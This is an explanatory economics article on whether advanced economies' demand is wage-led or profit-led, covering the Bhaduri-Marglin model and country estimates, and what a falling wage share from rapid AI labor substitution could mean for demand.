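# Are advanced economies wage-led, and what that means for rapid AI labor substitution

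## The wage share, total spending and the argument about AI

The wage share is the part of a country's national income that people receive as payment for their work. The rest, called the profit share, consists of dividends, interest, rent and the profits that companies keep. Economists have argued since the early nineteenth century about what happens to total spending when the wage share falls. Some expect spending to fall because workers are also customers, while others expect it to rise because cheaper labor makes investment more attractive and exports easier to sell. In 2026, several economists and investors extended this debate to artificial intelligence. If AI takes over paid work quickly, the wage share may fall, and they asked who would then buy what the machines produce.

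### Measuring the wage share

National accounts record what employers pay their employees, including employers' contributions to social insurance, but they record no wage for the self-employed. A self-employed plumber's income is partly a return to their work and partly a return to their van, so statisticians have to estimate how much of it to count as wages. The usual method credits each self-employed person with the average pay of an employee. For example, if an economy produces 100 and has 85 employees, who earn 51 in total, and 15 self-employed people, the raw wage share is 51 percent. Average employee pay is 0.6, so crediting all 100 workers with that amount gives an adjusted wage share of 60 percent.

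Without an adjustment of this kind, the wage share falls whenever employees go into business for themselves, even if nobody's earnings change. Britain had 3.3 million self-employed people in 2001 and 4.8 million in 2017, according to the Office for National Statistics. The choice of method also matters. An OECD paper, *Accounting for the self-employed in labour share estimates*, matched self-employed Americans with employees of the same sex, age group, industry and education, which raised the measured US labor share by 2.5 percentage points.

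The choice of denominator makes a larger difference. National income at market prices includes sales taxes and similar levies, which neither workers nor owners receive. Income at factor cost excludes these taxes and adds subsidies back. Denmark's wage share averages 66.2 percent at factor cost in the European Commission figures reproduced on the *Adjusted wage share* pages of DBnomics, a data service, but 57.3 percent in the DBnomics series at market prices. A wage share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure of income it uses. When the measure stays the same, the wage share moves slowly. For the fifteen countries that made up the European Union before 2004, the factor-cost figure stayed between about 64 and 72 percent through the whole series.

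### Wages as a cost and as a source of sales

Total demand is all spending on a country's output. It has four parts: household consumption, investment by firms (in machines, buildings and software), government spending, and net exports (exports minus imports). In this literature, "domestic demand" means consumption plus investment. When firms have idle machines and can find workers, they produce what they can sell, so output follows demand.

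Bhaduri and Marglin (1990), in *Unemployment and the real wage*, start from the observation that a wage is both a cost to the firm that pays it and purchasing power to the worker who receives it. Suppose one dollar of national income moves from wages to profits. If workers would have spent 90 cents of that dollar and owners spend 20, consumption drops by 70 cents. (These figures are illustrative, though economists do use similar ones.) Higher profit margins may lead firms to invest more, and lower labor costs may help them undersell foreign rivals. Total demand rises if investment and net exports together increase by more than 70 cents, and falls if they increase by less. A fall then grows through the multiplier, as people who have lost income cut their own spending.

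Workers spend more of an extra dollar than owners do partly because owners are richer, on average, and have already bought most of what they want. Di Maggio, Kermani and Majlesi (2020), in *Stock Market Returns and Consumption*, used Swedish records of households' shareholdings to measure something close to this. Households in the poorer half of the wealth distribution spent 23 of each extra 100 kronor in unrealized stock gains, while those in the top 30 percent spent about 3. All of these households owned shares, so the study compares richer shareholders with poorer ones rather than owners with workers. It also found that households at every level of wealth spend dividends much more readily than unrealized gains, which suggests that owners' spending depends on whether profits reach them as cash.

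Companies often retain part of their profits, and that money is saved before any household can spend it. The Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor emphasized this difference between corporate and household income. Pitelis (1997), in *On Kaldor and Pensions*, extended the idea to saving through occupational pension funds and found solid support for it in British data. Workers and owners overlap, since a nurse with a pension is partly both, but the theory requires only that a dollar of wages leads, on average, to more consumption than a dollar of profits.

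### Wage-led and profit-led demand

Demand is wage-led if it rises and falls with the wage share, and profit-led if it moves in the opposite direction. Economists call this the demand regime, and it is specific to a country and period. In *Macroeconomic effects of a declining wage share*, Dammerer, List and colleagues (2024) pose the question for "a given country during a specific time period." A country's domestic demand may be wage-led while its total demand is profit-led, because low wages increase its exports by more than they reduce sales at home. But Bhaduri and Marglin point out that not all countries can run trade surpluses at once.

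A wage-led economy can still grow when its wage share falls, if another source of demand makes up for the lost spending. Stockhammer and Onaran (2012), in *Wage-led growth*, argue that as wage shares fell across the advanced economies after 1980, household debt in some countries and export surpluses in others kept demand growing.

People often confuse the wage-led claim with other arguments for high pay. One is that well-paid workers are more productive because they work harder or have more reason to keep the job. That may be true, but it concerns how much an economy can produce, and Bhaduri and Marglin set it aside by fixing the amount of labor in each unit of output. It also need not involve a change in the wage share. If pay and output per worker both rise by 5 percent, wages and profits keep the same shares of income.

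Whether an economy is wage-led or profit-led also doesn't determine whether its wage share is fair. Someone may think a low wage share is unjust even where raising it would reduce employment, and someone with no interest in justice may want a higher one because it would increase output.

The wage-led claim is about wages rising across the whole economy, when each firm also gets a share of what other firms' workers spend. A single employer that raises pay alone does not recover the money through its own workers' purchases, although that story is often told about Henry Ford and the five-dollar day of 1914. Confusing the two is the mistake that matters most for AI. Suppose ten equal firms share a market and their workers spend half their pay there. A firm that pays out an extra $100 creates $50 of new sales but collects only $5 of that, so it is $95 worse off, while its nine competitors share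 the other $45 without having raised wages. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to layoffs: a firm that replaces workers with AI keeps the whole cost saving, which is their wages minus the cost of the AI, but loses only its own share of the spending those workers give up.

### Where the debate came from

In 1817 the framework-knitters of Leicester, who made stockings on hand-operated machines, resolved that cutting wages to undersell foreigners was "to gain one customer abroad and lose two at home." Bhaduri and Marglin quote the resolution as an early case of underconsumptionism, the view that low wages leave industry with too few buyers. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki and the Austrian Josef Steindl gave the view its modern form. Steindl's 1952 book on American capitalism, as King summarizes it in *Josef Steindl and capitalist stagnation*,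 traced slow growth to the rise of oligopoly, in which a few large firms in each industry raised profit margins, which left machines idle and so discouraged new investment. In these models a higher wage share always raised demand. In Richard Goodwin's 1967 model, *Goodwin or Kalecki in Demand?* notes, a higher wage share instead cut investment and slowed the whole economy. Bhaduri and Marglin's 1990 paper allowed for both results. Earlier Kaleckian models had tied investment to the overall rate of profit, in a form that Bhaduri (2020), in *Reforming Capitalist Democracies*, blames for making them one-sided. The 1990 model let investment respond separately to the profit share and to capacity utilization, which is how fully firms use their existing capacity. A higher wage share could then either raise or lower demand, and finding out which it did in a given country required statistical work.

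### The argument about AI

The fear that automation will eliminate demand for its own products is older than current AI. The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, finds it in books by Martin Ford and Jaron Lanier, and illustrates it with a hypothetical island. A hundred workers catch fish and pick coconuts with equipment that belongs to ten owners. The workers spend all they earn. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more. When someone automates fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and may even be better off, since fish is now cheap. When someone automates coconut picking as well, the workers have no jobs and no income. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners are the only buyers left and they want just 200.

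*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the investment research firm Citrini Research and the entrepreneur Alap Shah, brought a much more dramatic version of the argument to a wide public in February 2026. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment is 10.2 percent and the stock market is 38 percent below its peak. Companies lay off office workers and put the savings into more AI. The laid-off workers spend less, and the companies that lose sales protect their margins with still more AI, a loop with "no natural brake." The essay calls the result "Ghost GDP," output that appears in the national accounts while the money from it never reaches ordinary shoppers. The preface describes this as a scenario, not a prediction. Brady (2026), writing in *Fortune*, called the essay viral. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman rejected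 its economics but thought it might have contributed to an 800-point fall in the Dow Jones index.

Academic versions followed within weeks. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, describe an "AI slump" in which productivity rises while output falls and unemployment climbs. Taken apart, the reasoning has four premises:

1. AI lowers the wage share.
2. A lower wage share reduces demand.
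3. Policy and other spending do not make up the loss.
4. Firms acting alone do not prevent it.

The conclusion is that rapid AI labor substitution, the quick use of AI for tasks that paid workers used to do, causes a slump. Speed matters because workers need time to find other jobs and governments need time to respond. The conclusion follows only if all four premises are true. A reader who gives each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all four are true at about 24 percent. A slump could still have another cause, such as a wave of debt defaults, but this argument would not be the reason to expect it.

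The first premise is false if displaced workers soon find other work at similar pay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that this is roughly what happened after earlier waves of automation, as new kinds of jobs replaced the old. The premise is also false if AI makes the remaining workers so much more valuable that their pay keeps up with output. None of the theoretical work on AI slumps tests the premise, so that work is evidence only about the later steps. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the wage share equals the share of tasks that machines do not perform, so more automation lowers it by construction. Imas says that the essay takes the displacement as given and asks what would follow.

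If demand is profit-led, the second premise fails because investment and net exports rise by more than consumption falls. Krugman has a different objection, which also bears on the third premise. He argues that large productivity gains would lower prices, and that people in the rest of the economy would spend the money this saved them. He sees an exception only if the losers had heavy debts and had to cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs, and he finds no evidence of that. His argument is persuasive for gains that arrive as lower prices. But where firms keep their prices unchanged and take the cost savings as profit, the winners are mostly owners. Owners who save most of their gain do not replace the spending of workers who have lost their pay, so the exception is wider than Krugman allows and does not require the losers to be in debt.

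Even if private spending does fall, a slump need not follow. The central bank can cut interest rates, the government can spend more or tax less, and firms may build data centers on a scale that depends little on current profit margins. People may also find new things to want, as they did with air conditioning and foreign travel, to use Imas's examples. A rich owner who wants something new would keep spending, unlike the islander who stops at ten fish. Any of these, if large and quick enough, would make the third premise false. Fornaro and Wolf find that the same shock produces a boom if the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, and they say they are not predicting a slump. But they question whether the central bank could manage this alone, because automation may raise inflation at first, and full employment may later require an interest rate below zero, which a central bank has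 trouble setting.

The fourth premise is that firms will keep laying off workers even when they can see that layoffs are ruining their own market. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that each firm still gains by going ahead, because most of the lost sales fall on its competitors. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and hold back. The premise is therefore false in markets where one firm, or a few that can bind themselves to an agreement, would bear most of the lost sales. It is also false if weak sales make firms put off buying AI before much harm is done, which Citrini Research assumes will not happen.

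## How a lower wage share can raise or reduce demand

Bhaduri and Marglin's 1990 model shows when a lower wage share reduces demand, which is the second premise of the AI argument. The model uses two equations, one for saving and one for investment. Its simplest version leaves out foreign trade and government.

### Saving, investment and sales

Let u stand for capacity utilization, here output as a fraction of what the existing capital could produce, and p for the profit share. Total profits, measured against full-capacity output, are then p times u. Workers spend all their wages and owners save a fraction s of their profits, so

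saving = s p u

For investment, the straight-line form in the survey by Dammerer and colleagues is the easiest to work with:

investment = g0 + a p + b u

The number a measures how strongly firms' investment responds to the profit share, and b measures how strongly it responds to sales. The constant g0 covers everything else that affects investment.

Output settles where saving equals investment. If firms want to invest more than owners are saving, total spending exceeds output, stocks run down, and firms produce more until saving has caught up. Equating the two expressions and solving for u gives

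u = (g0 + a p) / (s p − b)

This works only if s p is greater than b, which economists call the Keynesian stability condition. When output rises by one unit, saving rises by s p and investment by b. If b were larger, any rise in output would raise investment by more than saving, so output would keep rising until it reached full capacity. A fall in output would likewise continue until output reached zero.

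Now suppose the profit share rises slightly, so that the wage share falls. Before output has had time to change, consumption drops by s u per unit of p, because that much more income goes into owners' savings. Investment rises by a. The net change in spending is a − s u, and the multiplier, 1/(s p − b), enlarges it:

change in u per unit of p = (a − s u) / (s p − b)

The denominator is positive, so demand is profit-led only if a exceeds s u. Since investment initially equals s p u, this condition holds only if a 1 percent rise in the profit share, at unchanged sales, raises investment by more than 1 percent. Firms with better margins but no additional customers seem unlikely to increase investment that much.

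Investment changes too, and by a different rule:

change in investment per unit of p = s (a p − b u) / (s p − b)

It rises if a p exceeds b u, that is, if the pull of better margins outweighs the drag of weaker sales.

### Three economies that differ only in how firms respond to profits

The illustrative values are s = 0.6, p = 0.4, b = 0.1 and u = 0.8. The value of a varies across economies, and g0 adjusts so that each economy starts from the same position.

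| a | Change in utilization per unit of p | Change in investment per unit of p | Demand | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.7 | −0.17 | wage-led | wage-led |
| 0.3 | −1.3 | +0.17 | wage-led | profit-led |
| 0.55 | +0.5 | +0.6 | profit-led | profit-led |

A one-unit increase in p would move all of national income from wages to profits, so percentage points are a better scale. If the profit share rises by one point, from 40 to 41 percent, utilization in the first economy falls by about 2.7 points, from 80 percent to a little over 77. Effects are this large because the assumed multiplier is about seven, far above realistic values, so only their signs matter here.

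In the first economy, even owners lose as a group, because output shrinks so much that total profits fall despite their larger share of it. Investment falls too. Bhaduri and Marglin call this case cooperative because a higher wage share would benefit both workers and owners. In the third economy, better profit margins lead firms to increase their spending on new equipment by more than consumption falls.

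Investment can boom even when demand is wage-led, a case people tend to overlook. In the middle economy, a one-point rise in the profit share raises investment by about 0.2 points of capacity but lowers consumption by about 1.5, so output falls by 1.3 points. Total profits rise, so firms buy new machines, but more of their old ones stand idle and workers lose jobs.

It follows that an economy has an investment regime as well as a demand regime, and the two can differ. Nor does the middle case depend on a lucky choice of numbers. With these values investment becomes profit-led once a passes 0.2, and demand only once it passes 0.48. The stability condition guarantees that the first threshold is always below the second. Heavy spending on AI equipment during a fall in the wage share would thus be no evidence that demand is profit-led. (Some of that spending might not be a response to profit margins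 at all, in which case it belongs in g0.)

Marglin and Bhaduri (1987), in *Profit Squeeze and Keynesian Theory*, use "wage-led growth" only for the first case, because by growth they mean growth of the capital stock. The middle economy is therefore profit-led in their terms, though it has wage-led demand in the terms used here.

They also think the industrial countries were in something like the first case just after the Second World War and had moved to the middle one by the late 1960s. Their evidence is that wage pressure in those years reduced the rate of profit as well as profit margins. That could not happen in the first case, since higher wages would have brought in enough extra sales to raise total profits. The third case would also fit, but they find the middle one more likely because it requires a smaller shift from where the economies began. They infer this from a broad historical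 pattern, and they admit that economists know relatively little about how saving and investment respond even near the economy's actual position.

### Why the older model always gave the same answer

In the Kaleckian models of the early 1980s, which Robert Rowthorn and Amitava Dutt developed independently, the profit term in the investment equation is the rate of profit, meaning profits relative to capital. In the present notation that rate is proportional to p u, so the equation becomes

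investment = g0 + a p u + b u

and the solution is

u = g0 / (p (s − a) − b)

A higher p always makes the denominator larger and utilization lower because of the stability condition. An extra unit of sales now raises investment by a p + b, and stability requires that sum to be less than s p, so a must be less than s. An extra dollar of profit therefore always adds more to saving than to investment, and the lost consumption outweighs the direct gain in investment. Investment ends up lower too. Every economy in the older model is in the first of the three cases.

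Bhaduri and Marglin replaced p u with p. Stability then restricts b, the response to sales, but not a. They argue that the same rate of profit can come from high margins and idle machines or from low margins and busy ones, and that a firm with a lot of idle capacity has little reason to build more. The older equation also has a separate term for utilization, but they show that this makes matters worse. A positive b in that equation means that investment rises when sales go up and margins fall just enough to leave the rate of profit unchanged. They see no general reason to believe that. Firms that worry about finding customers might invest more in that case, while firms that are confident of their sales and worry about margins would invest less.

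The effect of p on utilization can also be written as −(s g0 + a b)/(s p − b)², which can be positive only if g0 or b is negative. Dammerer and colleagues point to a negative b, but that would mean firms invest less when they sell more. With a positive b, profit-led demand needs a negative g0, and in the third economy above g0 is about −0.11. Taken literally, this means that investment would be negative if firms had no profits and no sales. The model is still usable, because a straight line is only an approximation near the economy's current position. But the negative g0 does confirm that profit-led demand, without trade, requires investment to respond more than in proportion.

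Some economists doubt that profit margins have much independent influence on investment. *Wage and Profit-led Growth* defends the view, which goes back to Kaldor, that investment is a derived demand, meaning that firms build the capacity they need to serve their customers. On that view, a is close to zero and the third case disappears, at least until trade is included.

### Adding trade

In an open economy, the wage share also affects net exports, because it changes labor costs per unit of output. Stockhammer and Onaran add the changes in consumption, investment and net exports, each measured at an unchanged level of income, and multiply the sum by the multiplier to get the total effect on demand. A positive multiplier changes the size of the effect but not its sign, so most researchers who want to know whether demand is wage-led estimate the three changes first and deal with the multiplier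 later.

Suppose a one-percentage-point fall in the wage share reduces consumption by 0.4 percent of GDP and raises investment by 0.1 percent. Domestic demand falls by 0.3 percent of GDP, so it is wage-led. If the country trades little and net exports rise by only 0.1 percent of GDP, total demand falls by 0.2 percent and is also wage-led. A multiplier of 1.5 increases that loss to 0.3 percent. In a small country that trades a great deal, net exports might rise by 0.5 percent of GDP. Total demand would then rise by 0.2 percent before the multiplier, making it profit-led.

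The gain of 0.5 assumes that labor costs abroad stay the same. Stockhammer and Onaran consider two countries that trade only with each other and both cut their wage shares. Each loses some or all of its price advantage and sells to a partner whose households are spending less. A country that would have gained by acting alone can end up with lower output. If AI reduced wage shares in most rich countries at about the same time, the domestic loss would be a better guide to the effect on demand than any one country's total.

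Bhaduri and Marglin note that firms adjust their orders for long-lived equipment more slowly than households adjust their spending, and that exports and imports adjust at a speed somewhere in between. A sudden fall in the wage share could therefore reduce demand at first, even where investment would eventually make up the loss.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The model assumes spare capacity. Once factories are full, more spending raises prices instead of output, and the distinction between wage-led and profit-led demand no longer applies. Below full capacity, the regime may itself depend on how much capacity firms are using. Bhaduri and Marglin conjecture in their 1990 paper that in a recession higher margins lead few firms to expand, so demand is wage-led, while in a boom the same margins cause investment to surge. If they are right, a slump that began with AI would make demand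 more strongly wage-led. This is plausible, but a would have to fall proportionally more than sales, because lower utilization also reduces s u, the threshold that a has to pass.

The assumption that workers never save is false, and it matters more than it appears to. If workers in the middle economy save 25 cents of each dollar, a shift of income from wages to profits reduces consumption only by the gap between the two saving rates. The threshold for a then drops from 0.48 to 0.28, and an economy with a = 0.3 becomes profit-led. The multiplier falls from about seven to about three and a half. Skott (2016), in *Weaknesses of 'wage-led growth'*, shows that saving out of wages can make demand profit-led even with the older investment equation. Marglin and Bhaduri concede that American households seem to save similar fractions of wages and property income, and base their case instead on saving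 by corporations and pension funds.

Stability is less certain than textbooks suggest. Skott worked out the long-run implications of equations that Özlem Onaran and Giorgos Galanis had estimated for the euro area. The ratio of investment to capital would rise by about 0.6 for each one-unit rise in the ratio of output to capital. The stability condition would then hold only if the overall saving rate exceeded 60 percent, and no advanced economy saves that much. If the condition fails, an economy that looks wage-led may be profit-led. Skott cautions that the 0.6 figure comes from equations that were not designed to estimate it. A response estimated from year-to-year changes may not last for decades, so his calculation gives more reason to distrust long-run conclusions from such equations than to believe that the euro area is unstable.

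The assumption that bears most directly on AI is that the wage share changes for reasons outside the model. Bhaduri and Marglin call this a thought experiment. In practice something has to change it, and Skott argues that the cause matters. Stronger unions and tougher competition policy could each raise the wage share by one point, but stronger unions might also alarm investors and lower g0, while competition policy might not. In the middle economy, this one-point rise adds 0.18 points of capacity to spending before the multiplier. If stronger unions also cut g0 by 0.3 points, demand would fall, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the economy was profit-led.

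Nikiforos (2016), in *Distribution-led Growth through Methodological Lenses*, replies that every useful model leaves out detail of this kind. A dollar spent on research and a dollar spent on office supplies have different effects, yet economists still find it helpful to speak of a government spending multiplier. The comparison is fair for someone who wants to know what usually happens when wage shares change. It is less help to someone asking about a single, unusual cause. AI would change the profit share and g0 together, and the model needs both changes:

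change in u = [(a − s u) × change in p + change in g0] / (s p − b)

Knowing the regime settles the sign of the first term only.

Causation may also run from demand to the wage share, as in Goodwin cycles, where a boom tightens the labor market and squeezes profits. *Goodwin or Kalecki in Demand?* reports signs of this reverse causation in quarterly data for twelve rich countries. Movements in consumption helped to predict later movements in the wage share in ten of them, while the wage share helped to predict consumption in only three.

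Finally, the model has no central bank. Marglin and Bhaduri defended leaving out the interest rate by arguing that real rates had stayed near zero from 1945 to 1980 while profit rates varied a good deal. A central bank that cuts rates whenever spending weakens could keep u unchanged, as it does in the boom version of Fornaro and Wolf's automation model. In a wage-led economy, a lower wage share would then reduce the interest rate instead of output.

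### Does demand matter only for a time?

Most mainstream economists accept that a fall in spending can cause a recession but doubt that it can hold output down for good. They argue that in the long run, wages and prices adjust until firms want to hire everyone who wants to work at the going wage. Output then depends on labor, capital and technology. A lower wage share might shift spending from consumption to investment, but total output would not fall for lack of buyers. On this view, persistent unemployment is a sign that real wages are too high.

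Marglin and Bhaduri reject the idea that one theory should govern the short run and another the long run. Households that save today do not order goods for future delivery, and firms have no market in which to sell their distant output in advance. Firms have to guess future demand, so investment depends on their confidence in the long run as well as the short run, and nothing guarantees that investment will match what people want to save at full employment. Marglin (2017), in *Wages, Prices, and Employment in a Keynesian Long Run*, extends the 1990 argument, assuming that capitalist firms can draw on an unlimited supply of labor.

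That assumption divides economists who agree that demand matters. Nikiforos considers an elastic labor supply an essential feature of a real capitalist economy. Skott accepts the assumption for many poorer countries but not for the United States, Japan or most of Europe, where output cannot forever grow faster than the workforce and its productivity. For growth over several decades in rich countries, Skott's argument is more convincing than Nikiforos's. But a shortage of workers limits only expansions, and Skott notes that without policy intervention growth could stay below its potential rate while unemployment kept rising. AI that displaced workers would also loosen the limit on expansions by making labor less scarce. The mainstream objection therefore does little to rule out a slump lasting two or three years, unless wages, prices or interest rates adjust within that time. Falling wages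 are a doubtful remedy where demand is wage-led, because they lower the wage share again unless prices fall as fast.

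## Country estimates built from consumption, investment and trade

Wage shares fell across the advanced economies after about 1980, and growth slowed. Onaran and Galanis (2012), in *Is aggregate demand wage-led or profit-led?*, report that euro area GDP grew by 5.3 percent a year in the 1960s and by 2.1 percent a year from 2000 to 2007. Much else changed over the same decades, so the coincidence is weak evidence that one caused the other. A structural estimate instead uses separate equations to measure how consumption, investment and net exports respond to the wage share, then adds up the results as percentages of GDP.

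Onaran and Galanis applied this method to sixteen members of the G20. To represent the European Union, they treat twelve western European members of the euro area as a single economy, and they also estimate Germany, France and Italy separately. Their annual data for the advanced economies run from 1960 to 2007, with the usual adjustment for the self-employed.

### Turning regressions into percentages of GDP

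For consumption, they relate the growth of household spending to the growth of total wages and of total profits:

growth of consumption = constant + cW × growth of wages + cR × growth of profits

These estimates use growth rates because consumption, wages and profits all rise over time, and two series that rise together can look related even when neither affects the other.

In the US estimates, a 1 percent rise in total wages raises consumption by 0.54 percent, while a 1 percent rise in total profits raises it by only 0.07 percent. These elasticities overstate the difference because 1 percent of wages is a much larger sum than 1 percent of profits. US consumption averaged 1.08 times total wages and 2.27 times total profits. Multiplying each elasticity by its ratio gives marginal propensities to consume of about 58 cents per extra dollar of wages and 15 cents per extra dollar of profits. Moving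 1 percent of GDP from wages to profits therefore lowers consumption by 0.43 percent of GDP.

The investment equation relates private investment to output and the profit share. Output captures the accelerator, firms' tendency to build capacity when their sales grow, and its effect is strong in every country. The profit share stands for expected profitability and the cash that firms can invest without borrowing, and its effect is weaker and less regular. For the US, the estimated elasticity is 0.08 with a standard error of about 0.15, so it is not statistically significant. Onaran and Galanis treat insignificant effects of income distribution as zero, so they enter zero for US investment. The US is the only advanced economy in their sample where profits have no significant effect on investment. Onaran, Stockhammer and Grafl had earlier found some response after deducting interest and dividends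 from profits, which suggests that US firms invest out of the profits they keep.

Calculating the trade effect takes several steps because foreign customers respond to prices, not wage shares. A one-point fall in the US wage share is a 1.46 percent fall in real unit labor costs, the labor cost of a unit of output relative to its price. Nominal unit labor costs, measured in dollars, must fall further because firms pass on part of the saving in lower prices. A 1 percent fall in nominal costs lowers US prices by 0.37 percent and real costs by the remaining 0.63 percent, so a one-point fall in the wage share requires a 2.3 percent fall in nominal costs.

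Export prices then fall by about 0.3 percent, and export volume rises by 0.09 percent. Since exports averaged only 7 percent of US GDP, the gain is less than 0.01 percent of GDP. Domestic prices fall by about 0.85 percent, which draws some buyers away from foreign goods. This reduces imports by 0.37 percent and adds another 0.03 percent of GDP. In total, net exports improve by about 0.04 percent of GDP, which replaces less than a tenth of the lost consumption.

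### Nine advanced economies

The same steps give the following effects of a one-point rise in the profit share, which is a one-point fall in the wage share. The figures are percentages of GDP before the multiplier. A negative total means demand is wage-led.

| Economy | Consumption | Investment | Net exports | Total | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area | −0.439 | +0.299 | +0.057 | −0.084 | wage-led |
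| Germany | −0.501 | +0.376 | +0.096 | −0.029 | wage-led |
| France | −0.305 | +0.088 | +0.198 | −0.020 | wage-led |
| Italy | −0.356 | +0.130 | +0.126 | −0.100 | wage-led |
| United Kingdom | −0.303 | +0.120 | +0.158 | −0.025 | wage-led |
| United States | −0.426 | 0 | +0.037 | −0.388 | wage-led |
| Japan | −0.353 | +0.284 | +0.055 | −0.014 | wage-led |
| Canada | −0.326 | +0.182 | +0.266 | +0.122 | profit-led |
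| Australia | −0.256 | +0.174 | +0.272 | +0.190 | profit-led |

In every country in the table, consumption falls by more than investment rises, so domestic demand is wage-led. Onaran and Galanis find the same in the other seven economies they studied, which include China, India and Mexico. Canada and Australia become profit-led only when trade is included.

Openness to trade explains much of the difference between countries. Canada's exports and imports each averaged more than a quarter of its GDP, three to four times the US ratios, and its trade volumes respond about twice as strongly to labor costs. A lower wage share therefore improves Canada's net exports seven times as much as it improves US net exports. Germany, France and Italy export between 17 and 21 percent of their GDP, but much of that goes to one another. The euro area as a whole exports only about 6 percent of its GDP to outsiders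 (counting goods but not services), and it gains less from lower labor costs than any of the three does alone.

Openness is only part of the explanation. Australia is the most profit-led economy in the table, even though it trades less relative to its GDP than Germany or the UK. Its imports are unusually sensitive to prices, and its consumption falls least when income moves to profits.

The signs in the last column are less certain than they look. Onaran and Galanis give no margins of error for the totals, but their regression results allow a rough check. For Japan, the standard error of the investment effect alone is around 0.1 percent of GDP, several times the total of −0.014. The uncertainty about investment is also larger than the total in Germany, France and the UK. These four economies were probably close to neutral, with trade roughly making up for the loss of domestic demand.

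The US result is much firmer. If US investment responded to profits as strongly as German investment does in the table, the US total would still be slightly negative. The total also stays negative without the rule that sets insignificant effects to zero. Using every estimated coefficient in the US consumption and investment equations changes it from −0.39 to about −0.29.

Earlier structural studies disagreed more. Samuel Bowles and Robert Boyer found in 1995 that Germany, France and Japan were profit-led, but they did not correct for the common upward trend in their data. Ro Naastepad and Servaas Storm later found the US and Japan profit-led because, unusually, even domestic demand was profit-led in their equations. According to the review in *Systems Estimation of a Structural Model of Distribution and Demand* (Blecker, Cauvel and Kim, 2020), all structural studies since about 2008 have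 found demand to be wage-led in the US and other large advanced economies. This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests, because a small group of economists wrote many of them with similar equations and overlapping data.

### When wage shares fall in many countries at once

The estimates in the table assume that the wage share changes in one country while the rest of the world stays the same. If wage shares also fall in Canada's trading partners, Canada loses most of its price advantage and sells to households with less to spend, as in Stockhammer and Onaran's two-country example.

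Onaran and Galanis built a model of thirteen economies, which produce more than 80 percent of world output, to measure both effects. It solves for the change in every country's GDP at the same time:

g = (I − H − T)⁻¹ (E + P) d

Here d lists the changes in profit shares and g lists the resulting percentage changes in GDP. E contains each country's own effect, as in the table above, and P contains the effect of its partners' lower prices on its net exports. H describes how a country's own spending responds to its income, which produces the multiplier, and T how its exports respond to its partners' incomes. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any matrix it multiplies unchanged, as the number one does for ordinary numbers.

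Canada's case can be followed step by step. When its wage share falls by one point and nobody else's does, demand rises by 0.12 percent of GDP before the multiplier. When all thirteen wage shares fall by one point, cheaper foreign goods turn that gain into a loss of 0.02 percent. Lower incomes abroad and the multiplier then increase the loss to 0.27 percent. The final effects on GDP, in percent, are these:

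| Economy | Wage share falls in this economy only | Wage share falls in all thirteen |
|---|---|---|
| Euro area | −0.133 | −0.245 |
| United Kingdom | −0.030 | −0.214 |
| United States | −0.808 | −0.921 |
| Japan | −0.034 | −0.179 |
| Canada | +0.148 | −0.269 |
| Australia | +0.268 | +0.172 |

World GDP falls by 0.36 percent. Only three of the thirteen economies, Australia, China and South Africa, still expand. The UK and Japan, whose GDP barely changed when each was considered alone, now lose about 0.2 percent each. If AI spreads through the rich countries together, the right-hand column is more relevant.

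The country weights implicit in the published model put the US at about 30 percent of world output, so the US loss accounts for roughly three quarters of the world total. Any doubt about the US consumption or investment equation therefore applies to the world result too.

The multipliers are also fairly high. The US multiplier is 2.1, which raises a loss of 0.43 percent of GDP to 0.92 percent once foreign incomes are included. Onaran and Galanis leave out the government, and they acknowledge that including it would make the multipliers smaller, since tax bills fall and benefit payments rise when incomes drop.

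Other simplifications make the estimated losses too small. The model holds wage shares constant in the countries that produce the remaining fifth of world output, so the thirteen countries can still gain export sales there. It also divides each country's exports among its trading partners by the size of their economies. Canada sells most of its exports to the US, where the loss is largest, so Canada's loss is probably greater than the model estimates.

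In the same model, if all thirteen economies raised their wage shares back to their most recent peaks, world GDP would rise by 2.8 percent and US GDP by 6.5 percent, while China's would fall by 7.4 percent. China's GDP would fall because its exports are extremely sensitive to labor costs in these estimates. Onaran and Galanis show that every country could grow if the wage-led economies returned to their peaks and the profit-led ones raised their wage shares by only one to three points. These scenarios multiply effects estimated from small yearly changes by as much as twenty, so they are a better guide to the direction of the effects than to their size.

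The world as a whole could in principle be profit-led, as the economist Arslan Razmi has argued, even though it has nobody to export to. In Bhaduri and Marglin's model, a closed economy can be profit-led, but only if investment responds strongly to profit margins. Onaran and Galanis found no such response in any of the sixteen economies they studied. Their case for a wage-led world therefore depends on the investment equations, which are the least stable part of the method.

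### Fifteen European countries, and an unstable investment effect

Onaran and Obst (2015), in *Wage-led growth in the EU15 Member States*, used almost the same equations for the fifteen countries that belonged to the European Union before 2004, with data from 1960 to 2013. When the wage share falls in one country alone, that country's output falls, except in Austria, Belgium, Denmark and Ireland. When it falls by one percentage point in all fifteen, Austria and Ireland also lose output, Belgium's gain shrinks almost to zero, and combined GDP falls by 0.30 percent. Estimating the equations for all countries together, which allows for Europe-wide shocks, gives a similar fall of 0.34 percent.

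The losses vary widely. Greece's GDP falls by 1.03 percent in the joint case, because profits have no significant effect on its investment and labor costs have no significant effect on its imports. The Netherlands loses 0.19 percent. Onaran and Obst describe the effect for Europe as a whole as not large. The wage share in these countries fell by roughly ten percentage points between its peak around 1980 and 2013. They estimate that reversing this three-decade decline would raise the fifteen countries' GDP by about 2.6 percent, a little more than one year's normal growth.

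They also weaken the claim that domestic demand is wage-led everywhere. In Belgium and Denmark, domestic demand is profit-led because investment rises by slightly more than consumption falls. Both countries have an unusually small gap between spending out of wages and out of profits, about 15 cents on the dollar, compared with 40 in Germany and 56 in Greece.

Onaran and Obst find that a lower wage share reduces total demand in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden but raises investment, even after allowing for the drop in sales. These countries resemble the middle economy in the theoretical examples. In Germany, Spain and the UK, among others, investment falls along with demand because firms respond more to lost sales than to better margins.

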